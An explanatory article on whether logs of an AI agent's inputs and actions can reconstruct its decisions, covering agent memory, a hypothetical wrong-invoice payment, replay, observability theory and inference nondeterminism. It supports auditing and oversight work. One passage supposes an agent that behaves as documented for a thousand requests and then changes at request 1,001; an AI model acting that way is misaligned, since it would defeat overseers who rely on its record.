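# Can input and action logs reconstruct the decisions of AI agents with internal memory?

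## What an agent's log contains and where its memory sits

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by itself. Given a goal, it picks a step, takes that step through a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, reads the result and picks the next one. Agents now edit code, deal with customers and buy things, and they sometimes surprise the people who run them. An investigator who wants to know what happened will normally start from the log, the record the software kept while the agent was running. A typical log contains the instructions the agent received and the actions it took. But many agents also have memory, which can change what they do without leaving a record in the log.

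### How a language-model agent works

Most current agents are built around a language model. The model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. It reads a sequence of tokens and computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it learned in training and normally stay the same while people use it.

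Nearly all leading models are transformers, at least in part. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. In each layer, the model also computes three more lists for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. Recomputing the old keys and values at every step would take a lot of unnecessary computation, so the software stores them in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains.

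A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness or scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes how the harness interprets the model's requests, reads the file or runs the search, and returns the result to the model for its next decision. This cycle may take a handful of model calls or thousands.

Before it answers or acts, a model often writes out some of its reasoning as text, called its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as a form of working memory because of how transformers pass information up through their layers. When the model processes a later token, it can use what the lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token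 and then reads that token. Any long enough chain of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point. Shorter reasoning need not, and Korbak and colleagues regard chains of thought as incomplete representations of the reasoning behind an answer.

### What goes into the log

An *input and action log* records only what reached the agent from outside and what it did in response, such as the user's request, a web page that a tool fetched, and an email the agent sent. A *full token record* holds every token the model read or wrote, so it also contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), any saved notes that the harness inserted, and the chain of thought, including reasoning that users never see.

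Real logs mostly fall somewhere between the two. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and report that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and running times, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind an action. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend an "activity log" that covers the inputs and outputs of every component, including reasoning traces. They also recommend that developers store the exact model version and settings such as the random seed, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Their activity log is much closer to a full token record than to an input and action log.

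Even the people running an agent may have to do some work to get a full token record, because the model's input comes partly from the task, partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that hosts the model. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn that reconstructing exactly what the agent saw "can be non-trivial". Hagar's TRACE, a software package for experiments on agents, addresses this by saving the complete context before each model call and the request that the harness then sends to the provider.

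Neither kind of record contains activations.

### Four places where memory can sit

Internal state here means anything inside the agent, other than its fixed weights and the current input, that can change its next action. Agents can store this state in quite different places, and a log that works well for one may be useless for another.

The most familiar kind of memory is the running text context, which contains the conversation so far, earlier tool results and the model's own earlier output. An input and action log captures the actions and the text that came from the user or from tools. It misses the system prompt, the chain of thought and anything the harness inserted or removed. The KV cache is also part of this kind of memory, since a transformer holds its context there while running. The tokens and the weights determine the cache's contents, so someone who has both can recompute it,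 apart from small numerical differences. For an ordinary transformer, a complete text record therefore provides much of what is needed to reconstruct its memory.

Recurrent networks keep their memory in a hidden state of fixed size. Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, set out the simplest modern version, linear attention. The network holds a grid of numbers S. When token t arrives, with key k and value v, it updates the grid and then reads from it with the query q to get an output o:

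Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ  and  oₜ = Sₜqₜ

The grid stays the same size whether it takes in a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. Each update replaces the previous state, whereas a KV cache adds a new entry and reuses the old ones. Later designs also shrink the previous state a little before each write, so old material fades. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one of them, Kimi Delta Attention, in which the layer looks up the value it currently holds for the new token's key and writes only the difference between that value and the new one. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, work this way.

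The input and action log of a robot controller that uses a recurrent network and no language may contain every camera image and motor command, but none of the values of the internal state that connected them. With a recurrent language model, the log may contain the tokens, and someone with the weights can recompute the states by running the model on those tokens from the beginning. If the log starts partway through, they can't do this, and the overwritten states are lost.

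Other agents search before they act. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, a game-playing system, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero learns a model of its environment and tries out moves in that model. It converts the positions so far into a hidden state. For a candidate move, it predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward, and from each hidden state it estimates which moves are promising and how the game will go. In board games it runs 800 such simulations for each search. The working data form a tree in which each node has a hidden state, and each branch has a running estimate of its value and a count of how often the search followed it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes the procedure, in which the counts start at zero and the final counts at the root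 set the probabilities for the real move.

An input and action log of a MuZero game records the positions and the moves played, but not the moves that MuZero searched but did not play, or how close the decision was. Saving the whole search tree would preserve the visit counts and values, but the hidden states would still be hard to interpret, because training never required them to match the true state of the game or to have any other set meaning.

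External memory sits outside the network, in files, databases or notes that an agent writes and later reads back. It is often the easiest kind of memory to log, but a note goes through several steps before it can affect anything. Hagar separates four: what the stored notes contain, which ones the system retrieves for this turn, how it words them, and how the wording reaches the model. The last step matters most for a log. If the agent opens a notes file with a tool, the log records an action and a result. If the harness instead puts the note into the system prompt, or into a message before the user's request that the interface doesn't display, an input and action log doesn't record it. A log can also miss what happened in earlier sessions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that operates a browser, whose log may not reveal whether the user or the agent had accepted a data collection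 policy in a previous session.

Surveys classify memory differently. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, group the KV cache and the recurrent state as "implicit" memory because both are by-products of the model's computation, with no separate means of reading or writing them. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) counts the weights as a separate kind of memory, alongside the context window and external stores. Recording the model version in the log is usually enough to identify the weights, because they are fixed. But Zhoubian and colleagues list exceptions, such as a design called Titans, that adjust some of their parameters during use, so the version number alone doesn't identify their weights.

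### The wrong invoice

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its bills. On Tuesday the agent reads an email from a supplier, Harlow, saying that invoice 1041 contained a mistake and that the company should pay invoice 1047 instead. The agent mixes up the numbers and saves a note to pay 1041 and ignore 1047. On Friday, in a new session, a clerk types "Please pay the Harlow invoice." The harness finds the note and places it before the request, where the clerk can't see it, and the agent pays 1041.

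Friday's input and action log has two entries, the clerk's request and the payment. It doesn't include invoice 1047 or the note.

### Reproducing, recovering, explaining

Guidance on agents tends to require that their decisions be reconstructible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, defines auditability as the principle that an agent's decisions and actions must remain "reconstructible and verifiable". This requirement is reasonable, but "reconstructible" covers at least three different tasks.

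*Reproducing the action* means using the record to produce the same payment again. *Recovering the state* means establishing what was inside the agent when it paid, which here includes the text of the note and, for some purposes, the model's activations as it read the note. *Explaining the choice* means finding out what would have had to be different for the agent to pay 1047, the right one, instead of 1041.

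Friday's log allows reproduction in a weak sense. It records the name of the payment tool and the invoice number, so anyone can issue the same payment in a test system. Many logs lack even this much detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes an action that a log covers from one that an auditor can recover from it, and gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. Friday's log is no help in recovering the agent's state.

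An investigator might give the same model the clerk's request without the note, and the model might still pay 1041, perhaps because it is the older of two open invoices. Because the action matches, the investigator could easily conclude that the log was sufficient and never find the note, which would remain in the database and could affect how the agent handles the next Harlow bill.

A full token record of Friday's session is much more useful because it contains the note. An investigator can read the text part of the agent's state and, with the weights, compute the activations. But the note's presence doesn't establish that it caused the choice, since the agent might have preferred the older invoice anyway. To find out, someone has to delete the note or correct its numbers and run the agent again, preferably many times. If the agent nearly always pays 1041 with the original note and 1047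 with the corrected one, the note is a decent explanation of the choice, even if no run reproduces Friday's output word for word.

Software that fills in missing reasoning is a poor substitute for such a test. Wang and colleagues describe Watson, a tool that constructs candidate reasoning from an agent's observable inputs and outputs. Given only Friday's two entries, such a tool would have to explain the payment without access to the note, and its explanation could sound sensible even if it were wrong.

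Friday's record is not enough to answer some questions. Explaining why the note had the numbers reversed requires the record of Tuesday's session. Even a detailed trace may not show who authorised the payment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a trace can be technically complete for developers who want to reproduce a failure and still not identify the request or policy that permitted the action.

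### Replay and re-execution

People use the word "replay" for two ways of running a recorded session again. Here, *replay* means running the agent's program again without running the model, while the software serves the program the recorded outputs of the model and the tools. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design for this in which the software computes a fingerprint of each complete request to the model, looks for the same fingerprint in the log and returns the stored reply. *Re-execution* means running the model on the recorded inputs, so that it computes its outputs again.

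Product labels don't follow this usage reliably. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs. In September 2026, the recorder's "exact" mode re-executed a run with the same weights, data and software environment, but the rerun could still diverge if the original run was not deterministic. In an October description (*NovaFabric*, 2026), "exact" is a report on whether a run qualifies, and the mode that reruns the agent's command with stored model results is called "mocked".

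Re-execution is the more informative of the two but the less dependable. Fixing the random seed isn't enough to make a run repeat. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) treats a seed as useful information about the settings, not a guarantee of repetition, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that a hosted model's output can vary with how the server groups requests. Live tools can also change the run. If the investigator re-executes Friday's session with them, the payment system now lists 1041 as paid, so the agent faces a different situation than it did on Friday. Frozen tool results avoid this problem until the agent makes a call that it didn't make the first time, because the record contains no result for that call.

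Replay has the opposite weakness, because the program receives the recorded reply and pays invoice 1041 regardless of what the model would do today. Suppose someone has corrected the note since Friday, so the note in the context now reads 1047. A replay tool that fingerprints the whole request will detect the change and can raise an error, but one that only returns the stored replies in order will pay invoice 1041 again.

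## Theory: what inputs and outputs can determine about hidden state

Since the 1950s, mathematicians and engineers have studied how much an observer can learn about a machine's internals from its inputs and outputs. Most of the machines in their proofs are far simpler than an AI agent (one famous example has only four states), which makes exact answers possible. The length of the record matters less than what the observer already knows about the machine.

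### A known machine with a known start

At each step, a machine in some state s receives an input u and moves to a new state. If its updates are deterministic, the same state and input always lead to the same next state, so a fixed rule f describes them:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

An observer who knows the update rule f, the starting state and all the inputs can compute the second state from the first, the third from the second, and so on to the end of the log. The observer doesn't need the recorded outputs for this, but they are a useful check. If a computed output disagrees with the logged one, the observer has the wrong rule, the wrong starting state or an incomplete list of inputs.

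A recurrent network that always starts from the same hidden state can meet these conditions, and researchers have trained such networks to play the puzzle game Sokoban. An ordinary transformer can meet them too. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a machine whose state is a sliding window of the most recent tokens. The weights and that window determine both the activations and the KV cache.

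The invoice agent doesn't meet the conditions on Friday. If the machine is the agent together with its notes, the faulty note is part of an unknown starting state. If the machine is the language model alone, the note is a missing input.

### An unknown starting state

If the observer knows the rule and the inputs but not the state at the start of the log, they have to use the outputs to infer that state.

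Control theorists call a system observable if its inputs and outputs are enough to determine its starting state. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea around 1960 for linear systems. In the simplest version, the state is a list of n numbers x, and two matrices give the next state and the output y:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ  and  yₜ = Cxₜ

The first output is Cx₀, the second is CAx₀, the third is CA²x₀, and so on. Stacking C, CA, ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ gives a single matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, which means the outputs provide n independent equations for the n unknown entries of x₀.

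The state of a cart rolling at constant speed consists of two numbers, its position and its speed. Two logged positions are enough to find both. If the cart is at 3 metres and a second later at 5 metres, it started at 3 metres and moves at 2 metres per second. A log of its speed would contain only 2, 2, 2 and so on, and you can't find the position from it, however long it gets.

Finite-state machines can fail in a subtler way. In 1956 Edward Moore described a four-state machine whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Calude and Calude (2002) go through his argument in *Automata*. The observer sees the output of the current state, gives an input, sees the output of the next state, and so on.

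| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Only state 4 outputs 1, so an observer can recognise it easily. States 1, 2 and 3 all output 0, but the observer can tell any two of them apart by choosing the right input for that pair. Input 0 separates states 1 and 2 because it moves state 1 to state 4, which outputs 1, and state 2 to state 1, which outputs 0. Input 1 separates states 1 and 3, and either input separates states 2 and 3.

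The experimenter has to choose which input to give first. If it is 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and from then on no experiment can determine which of them the machine started in. If it is 1, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, and the experimenter can no longer distinguish those two as starting states. So an observer can tell any two states apart with the right experiment, but no single experiment reveals the starting state in every case.

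A second copy of the machine in the same state would solve the problem. The experimenter could give 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. The two new outputs would be 1 and 0 from state 1, 0 and 0 from state 2, and 1 and 1 from state 3. This is realistic for software, because someone with a complete snapshot of an agent can start it from the same state as often as they like. Someone with only a log has a single finished run and can't try other inputs.

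### Finding the present state

A machine's present state is easier to determine than its starting state. With Moore's machine, one input is enough to determine the present state. After input 0, the outputs 1 then 0 mean that the machine is now in state 2, 0 then 1 mean state 4, and 0 then 0 mean state 1. The outputs 0 then 1 don't show whether the machine started in state 1 or state 3, but it is now in state 4 either way. An input sequence whose outputs always determine the machine's state at the end of the sequence is called a *homing sequence*.

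If a deterministic machine has finitely many states and known rules, an observer can choose inputs and use the outputs to determine which state it ends up in, provided that the machine is reduced, meaning no two of its states behave identically under all possible inputs. The observer keeps a list of the states the machine might be in, picks two, and gives the machine inputs that would make those two produce different outputs. Any output rules out at least one candidate, and the observer uses the known rules to update the others. Because the updates are deterministic, one candidate never becomes several, so a machine with n states needs at most n − 1 rounds.

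Liu and colleagues prove that if a language model's context window holds c tokens and each new token pushes out the oldest, an observer can learn the window's entire contents just by watching c new tokens arrive, even if they never see the original prompt. They call this property reconstructibility and distinguish it from observability, which is the ability to determine the initial state. The proof assumes that updates are deterministic and that no token stays in the window permanently. The argument fails if the harness keeps a system prompt there that the user can't see, because the same visible text is then compatible with several internal states.

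An investigator may also need to know the agent's past state rather than its present one. Suppose the invoice agent deletes each note after acting on it. By Friday evening its notes are empty, whether the numbers in the Harlow note were right or wrong. The investigator can be certain that the notes are empty and still not know what the agent had in memory when it paid.

The investigator didn't choose the inputs either. A homing sequence works because it contains inputs that separate the remaining candidates, while a log contains whatever people happened to ask for. If the next two hundred requests all concern other suppliers, an agent with the faulty note about Harlow may produce the same log as an agent with a correct one, even though one more request about Harlow could separate them.

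### An unknown machine

All of this assumes that the observer knows the machine's rule. Moore also considered someone who doesn't, such as an engineer trying to work out how an unfamiliar device operates. As *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains, Moore showed that no finite experiment can identify such a machine, because other machines would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in some further one.

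From a finite set of observations, an experimenter can write down some states and the transitions between them, but these could be either the entire machine or part of a larger one with states the experiment never reached. Suppose an agent has handled a thousand requests exactly as its documentation describes. A program that counts requests and changes its behaviour at request 1,001 would have produced the same log.

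Fields points out that observations can put a lower limit on the number of states but never an upper one. If a deterministic agent pays 1041 one day and 1047 another in response to identical inputs, it must have at least two states, but a hundred identical payments wouldn't show that it has only one.

How much this matters in practice depends on who is investigating. A developer who has the weights, the harness code and a copy of the notes knows the rule and only has to find the state, which is easier. A customer who reaches the agent through a web interface is much closer to Moore's engineer, particularly if the company changes the model or the harness without announcing it. That customer can still build and test a model of the agent, and it might be very good, but the theorem means that a perfect fit to the log never proves it is complete.

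### Random updates

If a machine's updates are random, knowing its rule and its starting state is no longer enough, since the same start and the same inputs can lead to different states. The best an observer can do is assign a probability to each state. Write bₜ(s) for the probability, given the log so far, that the machine is in state s at time t. After the next input uₜ and output yₜ₊₁, the new probability of a state s′ is proportional to

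P(yₜ₊₁ | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, uₜ) bₜ(s)

The sum applies the random update to the old probabilities. The factor in front then raises the probability of states that were likely to produce the logged output and lowers the rest.

Suppose an investigator thinks, before looking at Friday's log, that there is a 10% chance the agent had a faulty Harlow note. Suppose also that the agent pays 1041 in 95% of runs with the faulty note and in 30% of runs without it, because it sometimes prefers the older invoice. Seeing the payment then raises the probability of a faulty note to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.27), or about 26%. If the agent instead paid 1041 in only 1% of runs without the faulty note, the same payment would raise the probability to about 91%. The log is the same in both cases, so the investigator has to find out some other way how often the agent pays 1041 without the faulty note, most likely by running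 the agent.

Language models usually choose their tokens at random, but a full token record removes this source of uncertainty about their state. The record shows how each random choice came out, and the next update of the context depends on the chosen token, not on how likely it was. With only an input and action log, the investigator is left with a distribution over the many chains of thought that could have led from the clerk's request to the payment.

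### How much of the past still matters

So far the aim has been to recover the exact state, but some differences between states have no effect on anything the machine will do. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, give a way to count the differences that matter for a given task. They stop an agent partway through and consider all the histories it might have had. Two histories x and x′ are *continuation-equivalent* if, for every sequence of future inputs u that the task allows, the correct outputs are the same:

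F(x, u) = F(x′, u) for all allowed u

The Execution Information Requirement (EIR) is defined as log₂ N bits, where N is the number of groups formed by putting equivalent histories together. An agent that can't tell all N groups apart will sometimes be in the same state after two histories that require different answers, so it must get at least one of them wrong. An agent that knows which group its history belongs to needs no other information about the past.

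In the paper's example, an agent has been exploring a codebase to fix a timezone bug. It now only has to name the file to edit and decide whether the code should return an "aware" datetime, which includes a timezone, or a "naive" one, which doesn't. The agent could have reached this point by six routes. Two of them involve different exploration but lead to the same answers, the file dates.py and an aware datetime, so the agent can forget which of the two it took. A third also leads to dates.py but requires a naive datetime, so the agent must still distinguish it from the first two. The six routes lead to four distinct pairs of answers, so the EIR is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

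How much the agent must remember depends heavily on what could come next. In another of their tasks, each answer is the sum of a new number and two of the agent's last 16 answers, keeping only the final four digits. The agent learns which two it needs only when the step arrives, so with at least two steps to go, it has to retain all 16 values. That takes 16 × log₂ 10,000, or about 213 bits. If the agent only had to report one final total, it could keep a single four-digit running sum, which takes about 13 bits.

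How much an agent must remember also depends on how many steps remain. Suppose we add 5,000 to each of the 16 stored values. The sum of any two rises by 10,000, so its last four digits, and therefore the next answer, stay the same. The answer after that can differ, because it may combine the new result, which hasn't changed, with an old value, which has. An agent with one step left therefore doesn't need to distinguish the original values from the shifted ones, which saves exactly one bit of memory.

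The idea of merging pasts that have the same future is much older than language models. Mehrotra and colleagues connect it to the Myhill–Nerode equivalence in formal language theory and to "causal states" in physics, which group histories that give the same probabilities for future observations. They add the count for a specified task and LACUNA, a set of memory experiments built around that count.

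The EIR may not describe a particular agent, because F gives the correct outputs rather than the ones that agent would produce. A perfect agent would treat the two routes to dates.py alike, but a real one might remember a misleading comment it read on one of them and edit the wrong file. To reproduce what a real agent does, an investigator needs to group histories by that agent's behaviour, which can require many more groups. The EIR is also a worst-case figure, because it covers every history and every future input that the task allows, even very unlikely ones.

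Grouping states by actual behaviour still isn't enough to explain a decision. Suppose that on Friday one version of the invoice agent has the faulty note, and another has a note with the instruction to pay the oldest open invoice first. If the only request that can still arrive is to pay Harlow, and the agent shuts down afterwards, both versions will pay 1041, so their states belong to the same group. But someone who wanted the agent to pay 1047 would have to correct the numbers in one version and remove a rule in the other. An investigator can detect this difference only by looking inside the agent or changing something there.

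### Identical behaviour from different mechanisms

The same problem arises with neural networks, since two networks can behave alike through quite different internal mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much evidence it takes to establish a claim about those mechanisms, such as that some set of three components is enough to carry a piece of information. An experimenter can run several kinds of trial, which differ in how they set up the network and what they record.

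Their central quantity is an information distance, D*. Let θ be the network's true mechanism, let θ′ be any mechanism for which the claim would be false, and let wₐ be the share of trials of type a. Then

D*(θ) = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pᵃ(θ) ‖ Pᵃ(θ′))

Here Pᵃ(θ) is the distribution of results mechanism θ produces in trials of type a. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because possibly no θ′ attains it.) The KL divergence is the average evidence one trial provides for θ over θ′ when θ is true. So D* measures how quickly evidence builds up against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, if the experimenter uses the best mix of trials.

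He and colleagues prove that any procedure which wrongly accepts the claim with probability at most α, and which is certain to accept it eventually when θ is the true mechanism, needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α at 5%, log(1/α) is about 3.0, so a distance of 0.01 means at least 300 trials. If D* is zero, some false alternative produces the same results or comes arbitrarily close to them, and no number of trials will settle the matter. They also give a test that gets down to this minimum in the limit of very small α. An investigator with a finished log generally can't do as well, because the mix of trials is whatever happened to occur and not the best one.

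Their clearest example of a zero is a pair of tiny networks. One is recurrent and has four on/off units. Each unit turns on if an odd number of the other three are on, but random errors limit its reliability to between 78% and 85%. The other is a feed-forward chain, in which the first unit is on or off with equal probability and each later unit copies the one before it with about 70% reliability. The experimenter sets the first unit and looks at an output unit two updates later. In both networks, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever the other units were doing at the start.

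The match is exact. Over two updates of the recurrent network, the starting value of unit 1 reaches the output by three routes, and each of the other starting values reaches it by two. Pairs of the same value cancel in an odd-or-even calculation, so the output is unit 1's starting value plus some noise. Two noisy copying steps also produce a starting value plus noise, and He and colleagues chose the chain's reliability to make the amount of noise the same.

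The two networks are very different internally. He and colleagues compare them using integrated information, written φ, which measures how much less a network constrains its own past and future when it is cut into parts in the least damaging way. The measure comes from a contested theory of consciousness, but here they use it only as a property of the wiring that they can calculate exactly. φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Trials that set the input and read the output after two updates cannot distinguish the two networks.

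If the experimenter also records one interior unit, about 17 trials are enough to reach odds of 20 to 1. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. These figures assume a sensor that gives wrong readings 10% of the time.

The two networks are equivalent only at a delay of two updates. Their outputs differ after one update or three, so a log that captured more of the timing could distinguish them without any internal recording. He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward equivalent, but the two only have to match at that delay. Investigators can therefore learn more from adding a new kind of observation than from repeating the old kind many times.

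Recording only some of the internal units can also leave φ undetermined. When one of the four units goes unrecorded and the recording covers a single update, the results don't depend on that unit's reliability. Networks whose φ differs by as much as 1.13 bits then produce identical data, and the largest possible φ for a four-unit network is 1.21 bits. Recording a later update helps in this case. With two hidden units, even recordings of unlimited length can be insufficient, because the data may depend only on the product of the two units' accuracy scores. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 have the same product as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one of the hidden units by hand once removes the ambiguity.

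He and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks, which learned their own mechanisms, to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, so a log of their answers would be the same for each. To find which hidden units carried the odd-or-even information, the researchers ran a network on one string and replaced some units' values with values from another string. If the network then answered as if it had read the other string, those units were enough to carry the information. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

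Some of this variation may come from the 90% threshold. Sets that work 89% and 91% of the time may be doing nearly the same thing, but only the second counts. The number of trials needed also grows with the inverse square of the gap between a set's success rate and the threshold. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the best set of three attention heads (units within a layer that each separately compare queries and keys) succeeded 90.5% of the time, and confirming that it cleared 90% took a median of 93,916 interventions. In a model with the same architecture whose best pair of heads succeeded 96.3% of the time, it took 528.

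Someone who can intervene on a model's activations can often test claims like these with a practical number of interventions. In seven newer language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues tested 223 claims about which attention heads were enough for a task and confirmed 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. This required open weights, which no log of inputs and outputs could have replaced.

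### Several explanations with full access

Even someone who can see and change everything inside a network may find more than one explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output.

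They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they tried to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. Working in the other direction, they started from two different algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where changing the activations had the same effect as changing the matching step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

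The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one.

These are toy networks, and the tests are rather permissive. A circuit may compute XOR when it runs alone, but the complete network may not rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would also require a reason for leaving out the other components. The language models that He and colleagues examined give some grounds for optimism about narrower questions. In each of five models that differed only in their training seed, exactly one of 10,296 pairs of heads passed the 90% test. Searching for the smallest set of heads that carries an answer may therefore give a single result, even though asking which algorithm the network runs may give thousands.

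Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict behaviour or help people control it, so several can be acceptable at once. Rerunning the invoice agent with a corrected note, for example, doesn't require choosing between rival accounts of its circuits. Predicting how the agent will treat a new kind of note is harder, because accounts that predict the same behaviour in every case tested so far may predict different behaviour in the next one.

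## Why the same logged input can give a different output

People who send a language model the same text twice often get two different replies, even though in theory the same weights and text always give the same probabilities for the next token. One cause is random sampling, which whoever runs the model can control fairly easily. The other is rounding error, which varies with how busy the server is and normally isn't recorded in an agent's log.

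### Random sampling

A model computes a score for each possible next token. The software divides these scores by a setting called the temperature and then converts them to probabilities, so a low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. At temperature 0, the software takes the top token instead of drawing one at random, which is called greedy decoding.

Token sampling at higher temperatures can be repeatable too. Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. On a shared server, each request needs its own sequence, or one customer's request could change the random numbers that another customer gets. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang, an open-source engine for running language models, computes the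 random numbers from each request's seed. The same probabilities and seed then give the same token.

Greedy decoding or a saved seed removes the variation from sampling, but a rerun often still differs from the original because the model's probabilities change slightly between runs.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition to fit. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it first gets 1004, which rounds to 1000. The same thing happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets

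(1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1008

which rounds to 1010. The exact total is 1012.

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. But adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits, gives the same total in both orders.

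Extra digits make rounding errors smaller but don't remove them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that adds eight numbers whose exact total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different results, even though the program stores numbers to about 16 digits.

Running a transformer requires an enormous number of such sums. To compare a query with a key, for example, the software multiplies their matching entries and adds the products.

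### From a busy server to a different word

A server usually groups requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together, which makes much better use of its GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Requests arrive and finish all the time, so the batch size can change from one token to the next.

The batch size affects which kernel the server uses. A kernel is a GPU routine for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and different kernels or settings are fastest for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this changes the order of addition. For example, a GPU might have two processing units and a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers. If the batch has only one row, the kernel splits it to keep both units busy. Each unit adds two numbers, and the kernel then combines the results. If the batch has four rows, each unit gets whole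 rows and adds each one from left to right. With three-digit rounding, the row 1000, 4, 4, 4 adds up to 1010 if its request is processed alone and 1000 if it is batched with three others.

Real engines have several such switches. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the batch can determine how many pieces an attention kernel splits its sum into and how several GPUs combine their results. How the server processes a request's own tokens also matters. If it reads 100 tokens at once and then generates 50 one at a time, it groups the additions differently than if it reads all 150 at once.

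Most of these rounding differences don't change the output, because the most likely token is far enough ahead of the rest. They matter when the top two tokens are close in probability. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead. After that, each run continues from a different text, so later differences between the runs are much larger than rounding error.

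Some GPU kernels add results from parallel processors in the order they arrive, which is unpredictable, but running a language model normally doesn't require any of these kernels. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. It disagrees with the common explanation that outputs differ because of this unpredictable order, and quotes a passage in which Yuan and colleagues give roughly that explanation.

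So a server can be deterministic as a whole without being deterministic for any one user. If it processed exactly the same requests in the same batches, it would return the same outputs. But a user controls only their own request, and the other traffic changes from minute to minute. In the theory's terms, the other requests are a missing input. They don't pass any information to the user's request, but they can change how the server rounds its sums, and a single agent's log doesn't include them.

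### How often the output changes

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later on.

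The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were identical. The weights, prompt and temperature hadn't changed, so this is strong evidence that batching caused the variation.

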